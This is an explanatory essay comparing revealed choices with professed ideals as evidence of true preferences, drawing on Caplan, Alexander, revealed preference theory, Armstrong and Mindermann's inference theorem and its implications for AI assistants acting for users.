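# Do Revealed Choices or Professed Ideals Reflect a Person's True Preferences?

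## What is in dispute when choices and ideals come apart?

People often choose against the values they profess, and economists, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what the gap shows. One view holds that conduct reveals the real motive and that the ideal serves largely to impress others. The opposing view gives authority to what a person endorses on reflection, even when she acts otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Socrates held that no one who believes a better course is open to him will continue on a worse one. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference through choice alone, without reference to mental states. The proposal was very influential, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), although most economists never fully adopted it.

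A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. In the simplest formal version, she ranks X at least as high as Y if she picks X from a set of options that includes Y. A professed ideal is something she says, and usually believes, that she values or ought to do. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, the psychologist Tom Stafford imagines a music lover who talks at length about composers and concertos, but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year.

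### The drinker

The economist Bryan Caplan offered a harsher example in a blog post for Econlib (2007). A man loses his wife and children because he drinks, says he was a fool, and keeps drinking. If the man sincerely prefers alcohol to his family, Caplan suggests, he still has a reason to hide it, because people judge unrepentant sinners more harshly. The confession earns him some pity, and he can go on drinking either way. Caplan concluded that much talk about self-control, perhaps most of it, reflects social desirability bias and not a genuine inner conflict. Psychologists use this term for the tendency to answer questions in whatever way others will view favourably (Econlib, 2014). It is a form of signalling, which means doing or saying something because of what it leads others to believe about oneself.

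When Caplan repeated the example in another Econlib post (2014), several readers objected. One argued that the limits of a mind are physical limits, so saying the man likes whiskey better than his family is a little like saying a cancer patient likes cancer better than supporting his family.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), named two explanations for a man who drinks but says he regrets it. According to the Cynic's Theory, he prefers to drink and professes regret so that others will judge him less harshly. According to the Naive Theory, he wants to stop, but something in him overrides the wish.

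The Naive Theory describes akrasia, acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Under the philosopher Donald Davidson's stricter definition, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person acts akratically if she does one thing intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. If the drinker could not stop, his case would be compulsion, and if he did not really think sobriety better, there would be no conflict to explain.

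Another philosopher, R. M. Hare, allowed only those two escapes. He argued that to accept "I ought to stop" is to accept a command to oneself, "let me stop", and that anyone who sincerely accepts such a command carries it out if he can. So a man who goes on drinking either cannot stop or does not fully believe that he ought to. Hare used logic to reach roughly the same conclusion that Caplan drew from psychology and economics. The standard reply is that ordinary life contains too many counterexamples. J. L. Austin, for example, described calmly helping himself to two portions of ice cream at a college dinner, perhaps against his principles, without losing control of himself.

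Alexander once found the Cynic's Theory plausible but came to think it empty. He asked which part of the mind is supposed to prefer the whiskey. It did not seem to be the conscious part. When he wasted time on Reddit, he never thought of his wish to be studying as a trick to win respect. He had also tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, which would make little sense if he were trying to impress people. And if the regret is a signal, we should expect it to be sincere, since people who believe their own signals send more convincing ones.

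The Cynic's Theory in this form is a theory of self-deception, which means holding a flattering belief by avoiding or discounting the evidence against it. The taste for drink becomes a hidden motive: it helps to produce the behaviour, and the man does not acknowledge it, even to himself. But then, Alexander argued, the two theories describe the same facts. On both of them conscious thought determines what the man says about himself, and unconscious processes determine what he does. The Cynic complains that the conscious mind keeps sending false signals. The Naive theorist complains that the unconscious mind keeps hijacking the actions. All that remains between them is which preference to call "real" and to sympathise with. (Alexander himself sided with the conscious mind.)

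The argument that the two theories are equivalent holds only if everyone grants that the drinker's regret is sincere. Caplan's drinker "won't admit" what he prefers, which suggests that he knows it, whereas Alexander's drinker means it when he expresses regret. If the man is lying, the Cynic's Theory and the Naive Theory differ on a matter of fact, which one could check by watching what he says and does when he thinks he is alone. Alexander conceded as much in a footnote, saying that his report of his own struggles could itself be a signal. The equivalence also depends on the idea that people fool themselves in order to fool others, which Alexander called a classic finding of evolutionary psychology and one of his readers called a popular hypothesis with very little evidence.

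Caplan thought the market could test his view. In 2007 some academics at Yale were about to launch stickK, a company offering commitment devices, which are arrangements by which people restrict or penalise their own later choices. Customers would name a sum of money and forfeit it if they failed to lose a certain amount of weight. Caplan predicted that stickK would stay a niche business because most people who say they want to change do not. Alexander thought a lack of customers would not support the Cynic, because whatever part of the mind decides whether to drink the whiskey would presumably also decide whether to sign the contract. The two still disagreed in 2020, when Slate Star Codex's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* discussed another of Caplan's tests, whether changing incentives alone can change the behaviour.

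### The environmentalist

Alexander's second example suggests that the choice between the theories matters even if it is only a choice of label. A wealthy liberal belongs to many environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation. Yet she can't part with an SUV that burns a great deal of petrol, and laziness usually stops her from sorting her rubbish for recycling.

Alexander doesn't spell out how each theory would treat her, but the outline is fairly clear. A friend who accepts the Naive Theory will believe what she says she values and help her act on it. He might find a buyer for her SUV, put the recycling bins by the kitchen door, and see a fuel tax as helping her do what she already wants. A friend who accepts the Cynic's Theory will think she already has what she wants. He will help by finding a good mechanic for the SUV or telling her to stop feeling guilty,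 and he will suspect that the tax would make her worse off, judged by her own preferences. Both friends are trying to serve her preferences, but each would see the other's help as interference.

Her case also shows why people quarrel so bitterly over the label of hypocrisy. Hypocrisy here means a lasting gap between professed ideals and conduct that benefits the person, whether or not she is aware of it. She keeps the comfort of the car and the esteem of her fellow members. If challenged, she may say that the car is safer for the children, which may even be true. Such an explanation gives her deniability, meaning that she can account for a self-serving act in some other way, to others or to herself. Some of her subscriptions may have no audience, but even a donation that nobody hears about can be self-signalling, which means acting so as to keep a good opinion of oneself.

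Alexander complained that the economists' term "revealed preferences" is itself biased, because it implies that a purchase shows a person's true preferences, which false ones had obscured.

### Four meanings of "true preference"

In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen objected that theorists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, sum up his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually chooses. Philosophy, et cetera's *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces the passage. Sen thought that anyone with no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool". The phrase "true preference" can blur the same distinctions, and for the drinker it can mean at least four things.

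It can mean whatever best predicts his behaviour. In that sense he prefers drink, and nobody needs to know why. Some economists use the concept only in this sense. Ken Binmore, for example, holds that preferences describe patterns in choices and do not cause them. A good forecast would include the apologies as well as the drinking, since he reliably does both.

"Preference" can also mean what causes the behaviour. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, insists, as others do, that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so preferences can help to explain choices. Two men with identical bar bills may have different preferences in this sense if one enjoys the whiskey and the other dreads the night without it. In *On Sense and Preference*, James Fanciullo takes up Hausman's example of Jill, who would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband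 to stay sober. Fanciullo says that she has a "behavioural" preference for water, which counts everything that disposes her to act, and a "genuine" preference for wine, which counts only what attracts her. A waiter could predict her order by knowing only about the water, but to explain it he would also need to know about the wine and the promise. Unlike the drinker, Jill follows her ideal against her appetite, so what people do does not always show what they crave.

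A reflective preference is what a person would endorse after informed and unhurried thought. In the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, it is what someone would prefer after thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The encyclopedia adds that there seems to be no easy way to find this out from a person's actual preferences and circumstances. A reflective preference differs from a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have or to act on. If the drinker now wishes he did not want whiskey, he has a second-order desire, whether or not that wish would survive calm and informed thought.

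Finally, people sometimes use "what he truly wants" for what would be good for him. Philosophers disagree about what that is. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of theory. On the first, a person does well by being in certain states of mind, such as happiness or pleasure. On the second, she does well by getting what she prefers. On the third, called "objective list" theories, goods such as health and friendship benefit her whether or not she wants or enjoys them. None of these theories equates a person's good with what she would endorse. As Fanciullo points out, someone may choose to suffer a harm in another person's place without being irrational. She would endorse the choice on reflection, but it may still leave her worse off.

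Distinguishing these meanings resolves part of the dispute over the drinker. The Cynic is right about what predicts his drinking. If the man's regret would survive reflection, the Naive theorist is also right about what he would endorse, but neither Caplan nor Alexander shows whether it would.

That proviso matters because a professed ideal can fail to be a reflective preference. Sometimes the speaker never held the ideal. Hare noticed that people use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, so "I know I really ought to" may mean only that most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say so. Sometimes the speaker holds the ideal sincerely but would give it up if she thought harder. One of Alexander's readers defended the environmentalist by arguing that her own driving makes no noticeable difference to the environment, and that only collective action can get her what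 she wants. If she came to agree, she might keep the SUV, drop the ideal of personal sacrifice and go on voting for the tax. Her reflective preference would then match neither her professed ideal nor the Cynic's account of her. And sometimes a person may not have a definite preference yet. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which proposes using dialogue to draw out people's values for AI systems, cites research suggesting that in new situations people form their preferences while reflecting on them.

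### When an AI acts for someone

A friend of the drinker can sympathise, nag or change the subject without deciding which of his preferences is the true one, but an AI that orders his groceries has to either buy the whiskey or leave it out.

Developers already use both kinds of evidence. They train AI assistants on people's reactions to responses and increasingly tailor the assistants to what users say they want (Chen and Zheng, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026). In data on 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of a response mattered to them and then rated actual responses, Chen and Zheng found that the stated priorities only partly matched the ratings. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively through choices than through written statements, and often did not recognise which method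 served them better. But this was apparently because they had trouble putting their preferences into words, which the drinker does not. The paper also warns that when statements and choices really diverge, a person's true preferences may be unclear.

Some researchers want an AI to aim directly at endorsement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines a quantity, *D*<sub>refl</sub>(*τ*; *θ<sub>T</sub>*), that measures how dissatisfied a person would be with a course of events *τ*, judged by the preferences *θ<sub>T</sub>* she has at a later time *T*. It is high when she would then think a readily available change better, and low when she stably endorses what happened. The result depends on *T*, as the paper acknowledges. For example, the drinker may judge the same evening differently at midnight and at breakfast.

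The grocery order therefore depends on which target the AI uses. If it goes by what predicts his behaviour, it buys the bottle. If it goes by the cause, and the cause is dread of a sleepless night, it might look for something else that lets him sleep. If it goes by what he would endorse, it leaves the bottle out, assuming that his regret would hold up. If it goes by his good, it may leave the bottle out even if his regret would not hold up. Telling the AI to obey him does not avoid the problem, because he may give conflicting instructions, such as writing "no more whiskey" at noon and ordering a bottle at eleven that night.

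## What does a choice show about what a person wants?

Any single purchase fits some ranking of goods, so testing Samuelson's proposal requires comparing at least two choices. Economists compare them using a rule now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this rule, a person who chooses one item when another is available never chooses the second when the first is available. In symbols, let *C*(*A*) be the item she picks from a menu *A*. If *x* and *y* are different items on *A*, and *C*(*A*) = *x*, then *C*(*B*) ≠ *y* for every menu *B* that includes both.

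Suppose a café offers soup and salad on Monday, and a customer takes the soup. On Tuesday the café adds pie. If she takes the soup again or switches to the pie, she satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she takes the salad, she violates it, because she chose soup over salad on Monday and salad over soup on Tuesday, and no fixed ranking of the three dishes produces both choices.

Samuelson himself wrote about shoppers, whose menu is whatever they can afford. Suppose a shopper buys basket *x* at prices *p* and a different basket *y* at prices *q*. If *p*·*y* ≤ *p*·*x*, she could have afforded *y* when she bought *x*. The axiom then requires that *q*·*x* > *q*·*y*, meaning that she couldn't afford *x* when she bought *y*. Say she spends £10 a week. In the first week bread costs £1 and cheese £2, and she buys two loaves and four cheeses. In the second week the prices swap, and she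 buys four loaves and two cheeses. Each basket would have cost only £8 in the week when she bought the other, so she has violated the axiom.

If she obeys the axiom on every menu of two or three items, her choices fit a single ranking. Suppose she takes soup over salad, salad over pie, and pie over soup. When the café offers all three, she has to take one, and whichever she takes will contradict an earlier choice. The axiom therefore rules out such circles, and an economist can give each dish a number so that she always takes the dish with the highest number. Revealed preference theory then treats those numbers as her true utilities, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes in *Objects of revealed preference*. A ranking is enough when she knows what she will get, but when she is unsure, the economist also has to watch her choose between gambles to learn how much more she values one thing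 than another.

### The case for watching what people do

A choice usually requires giving something up, and a statement usually doesn't. The music lover in Stafford's example can praise concertos in one sentence, but listening to 847 hours of Taylor Swift takes five weeks, day and night. People also describe themselves loosely when the truth is ugly. Caplan points out in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* that people who turn down a party invitation routinely say "I can't come" when they mean that they don't want to. He sees this as avoiding an ugly remark without checking the words for literal accuracy, not as elaborate deceit.

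Economists also stay close to behaviour to keep their own values out of the analysis. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Botond Köszegi and Matthew Rabin (2008) describe, but don't share, the worry that once researchers allow that people choose wrongly, they may no longer be able to infer a person's welfare from her choices and may have to impose a measure of their own.

In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association voted to take homosexuality off its list of mental illnesses. According to Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, the psychiatrists' moral judgement had changed, or at least their willingness to express it, and no new test had refuted the old view. An observer who had judged preferences by conduct all along would have had nothing to retract, even about a man who said he wished he were straight. The example gives reason to doubt that professed ideals should always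 override conduct as evidence of what a person wants.

However, an economist still has to decide how to describe what the person chose. Schwarz imagines a person who takes an apple and leaves a banana. Perhaps she likes apples better, wanted to leave the banana for Schwarz, or prefers taking whatever is on the left. If the economist records only "apple over banana", he may get her values wrong. If he records every detail she might care about, including that she chose on a Monday afternoon in Paris, the same option never turns up twice, and there are no choices to compare using the weak axiom. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about bundles of goods. Schwarz replies that people care about other things too, so the resulting utility functions often misrepresent them.

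Good manners can lead a person to violate the weak axiom of revealed preference even when she follows a consistent rule. For example, a guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will choose a small slice over a medium one. If the host then adds a large slice, she will choose the medium one over the small one.

### What did she think she was choosing?

Hausman objects that a choice shows a preference only when combined with a claim about what the person believed. Someone who prefers apples to bananas may still take the banana if she thinks the apple is made of wax. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman defends this objection against several critics and calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". He holds that preferences are a person's own comparative evaluations of her options, and that they explain choices only together with beliefs.

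Accounting for a person's beliefs is harder than it looks. Johanna Thoma, one of the critics, suggested describing the options in a way that is consistent with what the person believes about them. Schwarz responds with the example of a man who knows he is choosing between a cup of water and a cup of petrol, but mixes them up and takes the petrol. The description "a cup of petrol" seems consistent with what he believed was on offer, yet nobody would conclude that he prefers petrol to water.

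Belief also comes in degrees. Suppose a woman values a real apple at 10, a banana at 8 and a wax apple at 0, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the apple in front of her is wax. The apple is then worth 7 to her on average, so she takes the banana, even though she likes apples better and thinks this one is probably real. Decision theorists can represent her choice as a gamble, but the observer then has to infer from her behaviour both how much she wants each fruit and how likely she thinks each outcome is.

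*Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2023) partly defends the behavioural view. It argues that patterns of choice can explain behaviour well when many different states of mind would produce the same pattern, or when people's surroundings cause much of their behaviour. Social scientists therefore have no reason to ban such explanations altogether. This is a fair point about explaining banana sales, but it is less helpful to someone who has to choose a fruit for the woman who suspects wax.

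Köszegi and Rabin propose to infer a person's beliefs from her behaviour as well. They start from a very weak assumption about what she wants, such as that she prefers more money to less. Her bets then show what she thinks is likely, and an economist can compare her beliefs with the real odds. If the two differ, the economist looks for a general theory of the mistake and uses it to interpret her other choices.

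In their simplest case, a person bets on a fair coin. If she bets on tails and tails comes up, she wins a dollar with probability 0.45. If she bets on heads and heads comes up, she wins it with probability 0.55. Let *t* be the probability she assigns to tails. By her estimate, a bet on tails wins with probability 0.45*t* and a bet on heads with probability 0.55(1 − *t*), so tails is the better bet only if *t* is greater than 0.55. If she bets on tails, and wants the dollar however the coin lands, she falsely believes that tails is more likely than heads.

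Suppose her bets imply that the probability of tails is 0.5 before any tosses, 0.55 after six heads in a row, and 0.45 after six tails. An economist unwilling to call this a mistake could say that she likes betting on change. Köszegi and Rabin think it far more plausible that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads. That belief also helps explain her other choices. After six heads she asks for blueberries if tails comes up and huckleberries if heads does, and after six tails she asks for the reverse. Both times she attaches the blueberries to the outcome she wrongly thinks more likely, so she must prefer them. As Köszegi and Rabin put it, "Preferences are revealed in behavior, even if they are not implemented by behavior." If she merely liked betting on change, these choices would not show which berry she prefers.

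Köszegi and Rabin apply the same method to people's forecasts of themselves. A person bets today on whether she will later order a starter or a full main course. If she bets on the main course when she is hungry now and on the starter when she is full now, but her later order depends only on how hungry she is later, then she has misjudged her future self. They call this error projection bias, which means that she underestimates how much a change in her state will change her preferences.

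They also ask whether an 18-year-old who begins a lifelong addiction has calculated correctly that it will make his life go best. Bets could help answer this. He could bet a small sum on whether he will be drinking heavily at thirty, and losing would show that he had predicted wrongly. The sum has to be small because a large one would act as a commitment device and change what he does. But bets only reveal errors in prediction, and the drinker of the previous section may make none. If he bets at noon that he will be drunk by midnight and wins, the economist still won't know whether to help him drink or help him avoid regretting it.

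An economist who finds all this too speculative might look at what the ordinary method already takes for granted. Köszegi and Rabin construct a deliberately absurd person who cares about the menu as well as the outcome. When she can choose between cake and a painful death, she prefers cake:

*u*(cake | {cake, death}) > *u*(death | {cake, death})

But when someone else decides for her and leaves her no choice, she would be happier with death:

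*u*(death | {death}) > *u*(cake | {cake})

Suppose a person picks cake over death every time she is asked, yet the best policy for her is to impose death, because making the choice herself changes how she ranks the two. Asking her to choose between a menu with only cake and a menu with only death doesn't help, because both outcomes are available to her again. Nobody believes such a person exists, but to rule her out, an economist has to assume that making the choice herself doesn't affect how she ranks the outcomes, and her choices can't confirm that. Köszegi and Rabin add that much psychology suggests the assumption is often unreasonable in less extreme cases.

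### Eight evenings of cake

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who studied how machines might learn human preferences, proved a theorem about this kind of difficulty. Their 2017 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separates what a person wants from how she acts on those wants.

Their set-up has three parts. A *policy* π assigns an action to every state the person might be in. A *reward function* *R* represents what she wants by giving each action in each state a value between −1 and 1. A *planner* *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and represents all her rationality, biases and lapses. The observer sees the policy and tries to find a pair (*p*, *R*) such that *p*(*R*) = π.

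For any planner *p*, define an opposite planner −*p* that treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Give this opposite planner the opposite reward, and the two minus signs cancel:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

A rational person who wants *R* and an anti-rational person who wants the reverse of *R* therefore do exactly the same things.

Suppose a woman eats cake on eight evenings out of ten. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a person always acts the same way in the same state, so each evening counts as a separate state. At least four explanations fit her choices on all ten evenings.

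| Account | What she wants (*R*) | How she decides (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Cake lover | 1 for whatever she does that evening, 0 for the alternative | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Perverse eater | −1 for whatever she does that evening, 0 for the alternative | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 for everything | Does the same thing whatever the rewards are |
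| Dieter | 1 for going without and 0 for cake, every evening | Follows her wishes when the cake is out of sight, and eats it when it is in view |

The cake lover wants cake on eight of the ten evenings and would rather skip it on the other two, while the perverse eater hates what she does on all ten. Someone who wanted to help the perverse eater would take the cake away on the eight evenings when she eats it and urge her to eat it on the two when she refuses. The dieter's opposite wants cake every evening but doesn't take it when it is out of sight, which wouldn't be strange if she simply forgot about it.

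Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows a person's whole policy and can predict everything she will do. Even then, any reward function fits her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, so more data will not help. The *regret* of a course of action is the reward she loses compared with the best course. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function he cannot rule out makes her regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

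Occam's razor, the usual rule of choosing the simplest hypothesis when several fit, does little to narrow down these accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying *p* to *R* gives the policy and takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. But the cake lover, the perverse eater and the creature of habit can all be built from the policy with a few short instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever she does", so they are about as simple as any account that fits can be. Turning a reasonable account into its opposite takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple.

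They suspect that the razor actually favors the silly accounts, since a reasonable one is probably more complicated because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine, so a reasonable planner would have to include the size of the effect for each. They offer this part as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments. Even the part they proved assumes an ordinary programming language, because one could always invent a language in which the right answer is a single character.

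Yet people often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. Köszegi and Rabin make one when they suppose that the bettor wants the dollar, since a bettor who hated money and always chose badly would place the same bets.

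The theorem still applies if an observer listens to what the woman says about cake, because speaking is also an action. If she tells a friend that she means to give up cake, the perverse account can explain that too, by supposing that she says whatever serves her least. An observer who believes her has assumed that people mostly try to tell the truth about what they want. That assumption is sensible, but it has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which something as trivial as the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

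The theorem matters more for the choice between the cake lover and the dieter than for the perverse eater, whom nobody takes seriously. Sane observers find the first two believable, so shared assumptions don't settle which she is. Caplan in effect assumes that the drinker's planner is close to rational, and infers his wants from his drinking. Alexander assumes that the drinker reports his wants honestly but has a planner that often goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann think that economists' assumption of rationality is often an acceptable approximation. They add that failing to reach a goal within her power doesn't show that a person wanted to fail.

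### When everyone else has an account

A well-informed person who makes no mistake can still choose something she wishes did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2023) asked college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok and Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. The average student wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram if other students kept their accounts. But if other students' accounts would be deactivated too, the average student was willing to pay $28 for the TikTok deactivation and $10 for the Instagram one.

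These answers don't violate the weak axiom. A student may like it best when nobody is on TikTok, next best when everybody is, and least when she alone is off it. That ranking explains why she demands money to leave on her own and would pay for everyone to leave together. But in ordinary life she never gets to choose the option she likes best. An observer of her app use, such as a recommender system that learns from her clicks, gets evidence only about the other two options and could easily conclude that she is glad the app exists.

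Some students would miss the apps in any case, which the averages don't show, and four weeks among college students is limited evidence about social media in general. Even so, the experiment shows that the behavioural method can be corrected by studying new choices rather than turning to opinions. The researchers offered the students a choice that nobody had offered them before, and put a price on it.

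The environmentalist with the SUV may be in the same position. If only collective action can get her what she wants, the same preferences can lead her to keep the car and vote for the tax. In that case, her driving shows only how she ranks the options she can bring about by herself.

### The gun-to-the-head test

Caplan uses choices more aggressively. His 2006 article follows consumer theory in explaining behaviour by preferences and constraints. He argues that influenza is a constraint, because it reduces what a person can do, while most mental illnesses affect only what a person wants to do. On this account, alcoholism is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods. Caplan builds on the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who called mental illness a myth and thought that psychiatric diagnoses were moral judgements presented as medical ones.

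For doubtful cases, Caplan proposes a gun-to-the-head test to see whether incentives alone can change the behaviour. If an alcoholic stops drinking when someone points a gun at him, he could have stayed sober all along and preferred not to. A paralysed man will not walk, whatever the threat. If the threat fails, Caplan thinks it highly likely, though not certain, that the person could not have complied.

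Caplan says much weaker incentives also work. He cites studies in which people bought less of a hard drug when its price rose, and others in which a high percentage of heavy alcohol and drug users stopped completely for a moderate payment.

The test also seems to cover compulsions. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who washes her hands repeatedly would presumably stop at gunpoint. A reader who made this point in a comment on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* also passed on another commenter's reply, which was that a man with a broken foot could climb stairs if someone threatened to shoot him, so by Caplan's reasoning nothing is wrong with his foot and he just prefers not to use the stairs.

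*Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (Alexander, 2015) opens by comparing Alice, who has depression and attention problems, with Bob, a hard-working executive who has the flu. Both stay home from work, cannot concentrate and lie in bed all day, and both would like to be doing more. Caplan says that Alice has different preferences and Bob has a constraint. Alexander objects that Caplan must be relying on his assumptions about the causes, because the two behave the same way.

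He also addresses sincerity with the story of a drinker who goes sober and attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. After one very bad day, the man gets drunk, feels so ashamed that he attempts suicide, and returns to his meetings once he recovers. If his regret is a cover for a preference for drinking, he has gone to extreme lengths to maintain it, when hardly anyone would have blamed him for a single binge. The best case for revealed preference is that acts requiring sacrifice are more believable than acts requiring little. Three years of meetings are also conduct, so the same argument supports the sincerity of his wish to be sober.

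Just before Alexander's 2020 essay, Caplan answered that illness can change both what a person is able to do and what he wants to do. When Caplan is sick, he can lift less weight at the gym and also doesn't feel like lifting. The flu still counts as a disease because it lowers his ability. As for the relapsed drinker, Caplan argues that the excuse "I have a disease" is so convenient that heavy drinkers offer it without experiencing it as deception. He adds that people often wish they had different preferences, and that wishing doesn't turn a preference into a disease. Remorse doesn't show that someone is sick either. Judas felt guilty and hanged himself after betraying Jesus, and nobody thinks this shows he was ill. Caplan also denies that the distinction between preferences and constraints is a crude simplification, because whatever a person does, he either wanted to do it or had to.

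Alexander considered the weightlifting irrelevant, since people who complain about the flu are not complaining about how much they can bench press. On Slate Star Codex he gave examples that involve no such loss of strength. He once had shingles without a visible rash and scratched himself constantly, but at gunpoint he would have sat on his hands. A person with a migraine lies in a dark room and groans, but would go to a loud party to save her life. A strict behaviourist would have to say that she has come to prefer dark rooms. If Caplan replies that the migraine hurts, he is appealing to inner states, and must then also take the depressed person's misery into account.

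Alexander then turned to OCD. He wrote that an infection can cause some childhood cases, and that a patient may feel driven to wash his hands fifty times a day without enjoying it or thinking it reasonable. He compared this patient with someone who scratches because of shingles, and saw no reason to sympathise with only one of them.

He explains why the gun works with made-up numbers. Alice wants to attend her child's wedding with a strength of 100, but a migraine gives her an urge of strength 200 to stay in her room, so she stays and is miserable about it. If someone threatens to shoot her unless she goes, her fear of death adds 9,999 to the 100, and she goes. The threat shows that a strong enough motive can overcome the urge, but on an ordinary day she has no such motive.

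In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander imagines a demon who fits a dimmer switch to the nerves in his legs. At 100 per cent he walks normally, and at zero he is paralysed. At 25 per cent he can shuffle a short way in extreme pain if the demon threatens to kill him, but at 24 per cent he cannot walk even then. By Caplan's gun test, he merely prefers not to walk at 25 per cent but is disabled at 24 per cent. He says that Caplan has never addressed the migraine case, and quotes Caplan's later rule that no preference is a disease, "no matter how bizarre or horrible".

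Much of this dispute is about what to call a disease, and Alexander admits he has only rough answers to that. His own approach has awkward results for a gay man in a strict religious community who would rather be straight, the sort of case Caplan raises against him. The gun test shows whether a person is able to change their behavior, but it shows less about what they want than its name or its critics suggest. Many drinkers stop for a moderate payment, which is evidence against the claim that they literally cannot stop. But the dispute is about the difference between a man who wants to drink and a man who wants to stop but keeps giving in, and both are equally able to drink less and would do so if someone paid them.

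Caplan and Alexander also agree on more of the facts than their titles suggest. Caplan accepts that most depressed people don't want to be depressed, and calls this a preference about preferences, or a second-order desire. Alexander calls the preferences people wish to have "goals" and those they would rather be without "urges". Caplan still counts an urge as a preference like any other, while Alexander thinks a person who acts on her urges against her goals is worse off.

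### What would she do if things were different?

A more demanding version of the behavioural view, which might be called conditional revealed preference, avoids some of these problems. It holds that a claim about someone's values should predict what she would do in circumstances quite unlike her present ones, including some where she has different information or expects other people to act differently. "She values TikTok" then has to fit her hours of use and also predict what she would do if her friends left. Bursztyn and his colleagues found that many predictions of that sort would be wrong.

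The readers who argued about OCD were already using this approach. One defended Caplan by suggesting that a compulsive hand-washer wants extreme certainty that her hands are clean, rather than the washing itself. Perhaps she wants odds of a million to one, where most people settle for a hundred to one. If that is right, she should stop once she gets better evidence. Another participant described something close to this. He crosses his fingers in an odd pattern while he locks the door and keeps them crossed until he can write down the time. Afterwards, he can look at the note instead of going back to check. Others described rituals that don't fit the theory. One touches a red dish whenever he leaves by the back door, out of a nagging fear that his mother will otherwise die, though he knows the dish makes no difference. More evidence about the dish would not free him from the ritual. So people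 can repeat an act for different reasons, and we can tell those reasons apart by seeing whether the behavior changes when circumstances do.

We can ask similar questions about the drinker. Would he keep drinking if he could sleep without it? Would he keep trying to stop if he moved to a city where nobody knew him and nobody disapproved? If he wants to be rid of the habit, he should welcome a pill that removes the craving, even one he could take in secret. Suppose he learned one new fact about his liver but was as tired and lonely as before. What he did next would also be evidence of what he wants, so a case can be useful without perfect information or a calm mind.

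This position keeps much of the behavioural view. Conduct is still the evidence, and a professed ideal that would not affect what a person did in any circumstances does not count just because she expresses it sincerely. Statements that people can make without consequence are still suspect. But one choice, or even a lifetime of choices in the same situation, cannot reveal a preference without further argument. The observer also needs an account of what the person believed, what mistakes she tends to make and what she expected others to do, and he may have to defend it against other accounts that fit her past conduct equally well.

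The extra predictions cannot distinguish the perverse eater from the cake lover, because the two share a policy, and a policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense covers every state a person might be in. No experiment will separate them, so an observer has to rule out the perverse eater on other grounds. The dieter and the cake lover are easier to tell apart, because they would act differently if someone offered to keep the cake out of sight permanently.

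## How strong is the evidence that hidden motives drive behaviour?

Even if the woman accepts an offer to keep the cake out of sight, her choice doesn't show why she wants to eat less of it, or whether she talks about her diet mainly to impress her friends. The Cynic's Theory is a claim about such motives. Its fullest defence is *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), by the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson.

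In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Simler and Hanson argue that because people constantly judge one another's motives, they benefit from stressing their attractive motives and playing down the ugly ones. They think people do this in their own heads as well as in conversation, because conscious thought is partly a rehearsal of what they are ready to tell others. The "elephant" is selfishness, along with the competition for status and the lies that go with it.

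The book covers ten areas of life, including school, charity, politics and medicine. For each, Simler and Hanson name the purpose that people cite in public, list behaviour that it explains badly, and propose another that explains the behaviour better. Hanson has made both bold and modest claims for the theory. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), he traced "well over 90 percent" of behaviour in rich societies to signalling. The book claims only that hidden motives are common and important, and Simler and Hanson expected most readers to accept about 70 per cent of it. Almost nine years after it came out, Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that stated motives usually have some power, "just far less than we think". Hardly anyone denies that people sometimes have motives they don't admit, so the dispute is about how often they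 do and how much those motives matter.

### Medicine as a way to show care
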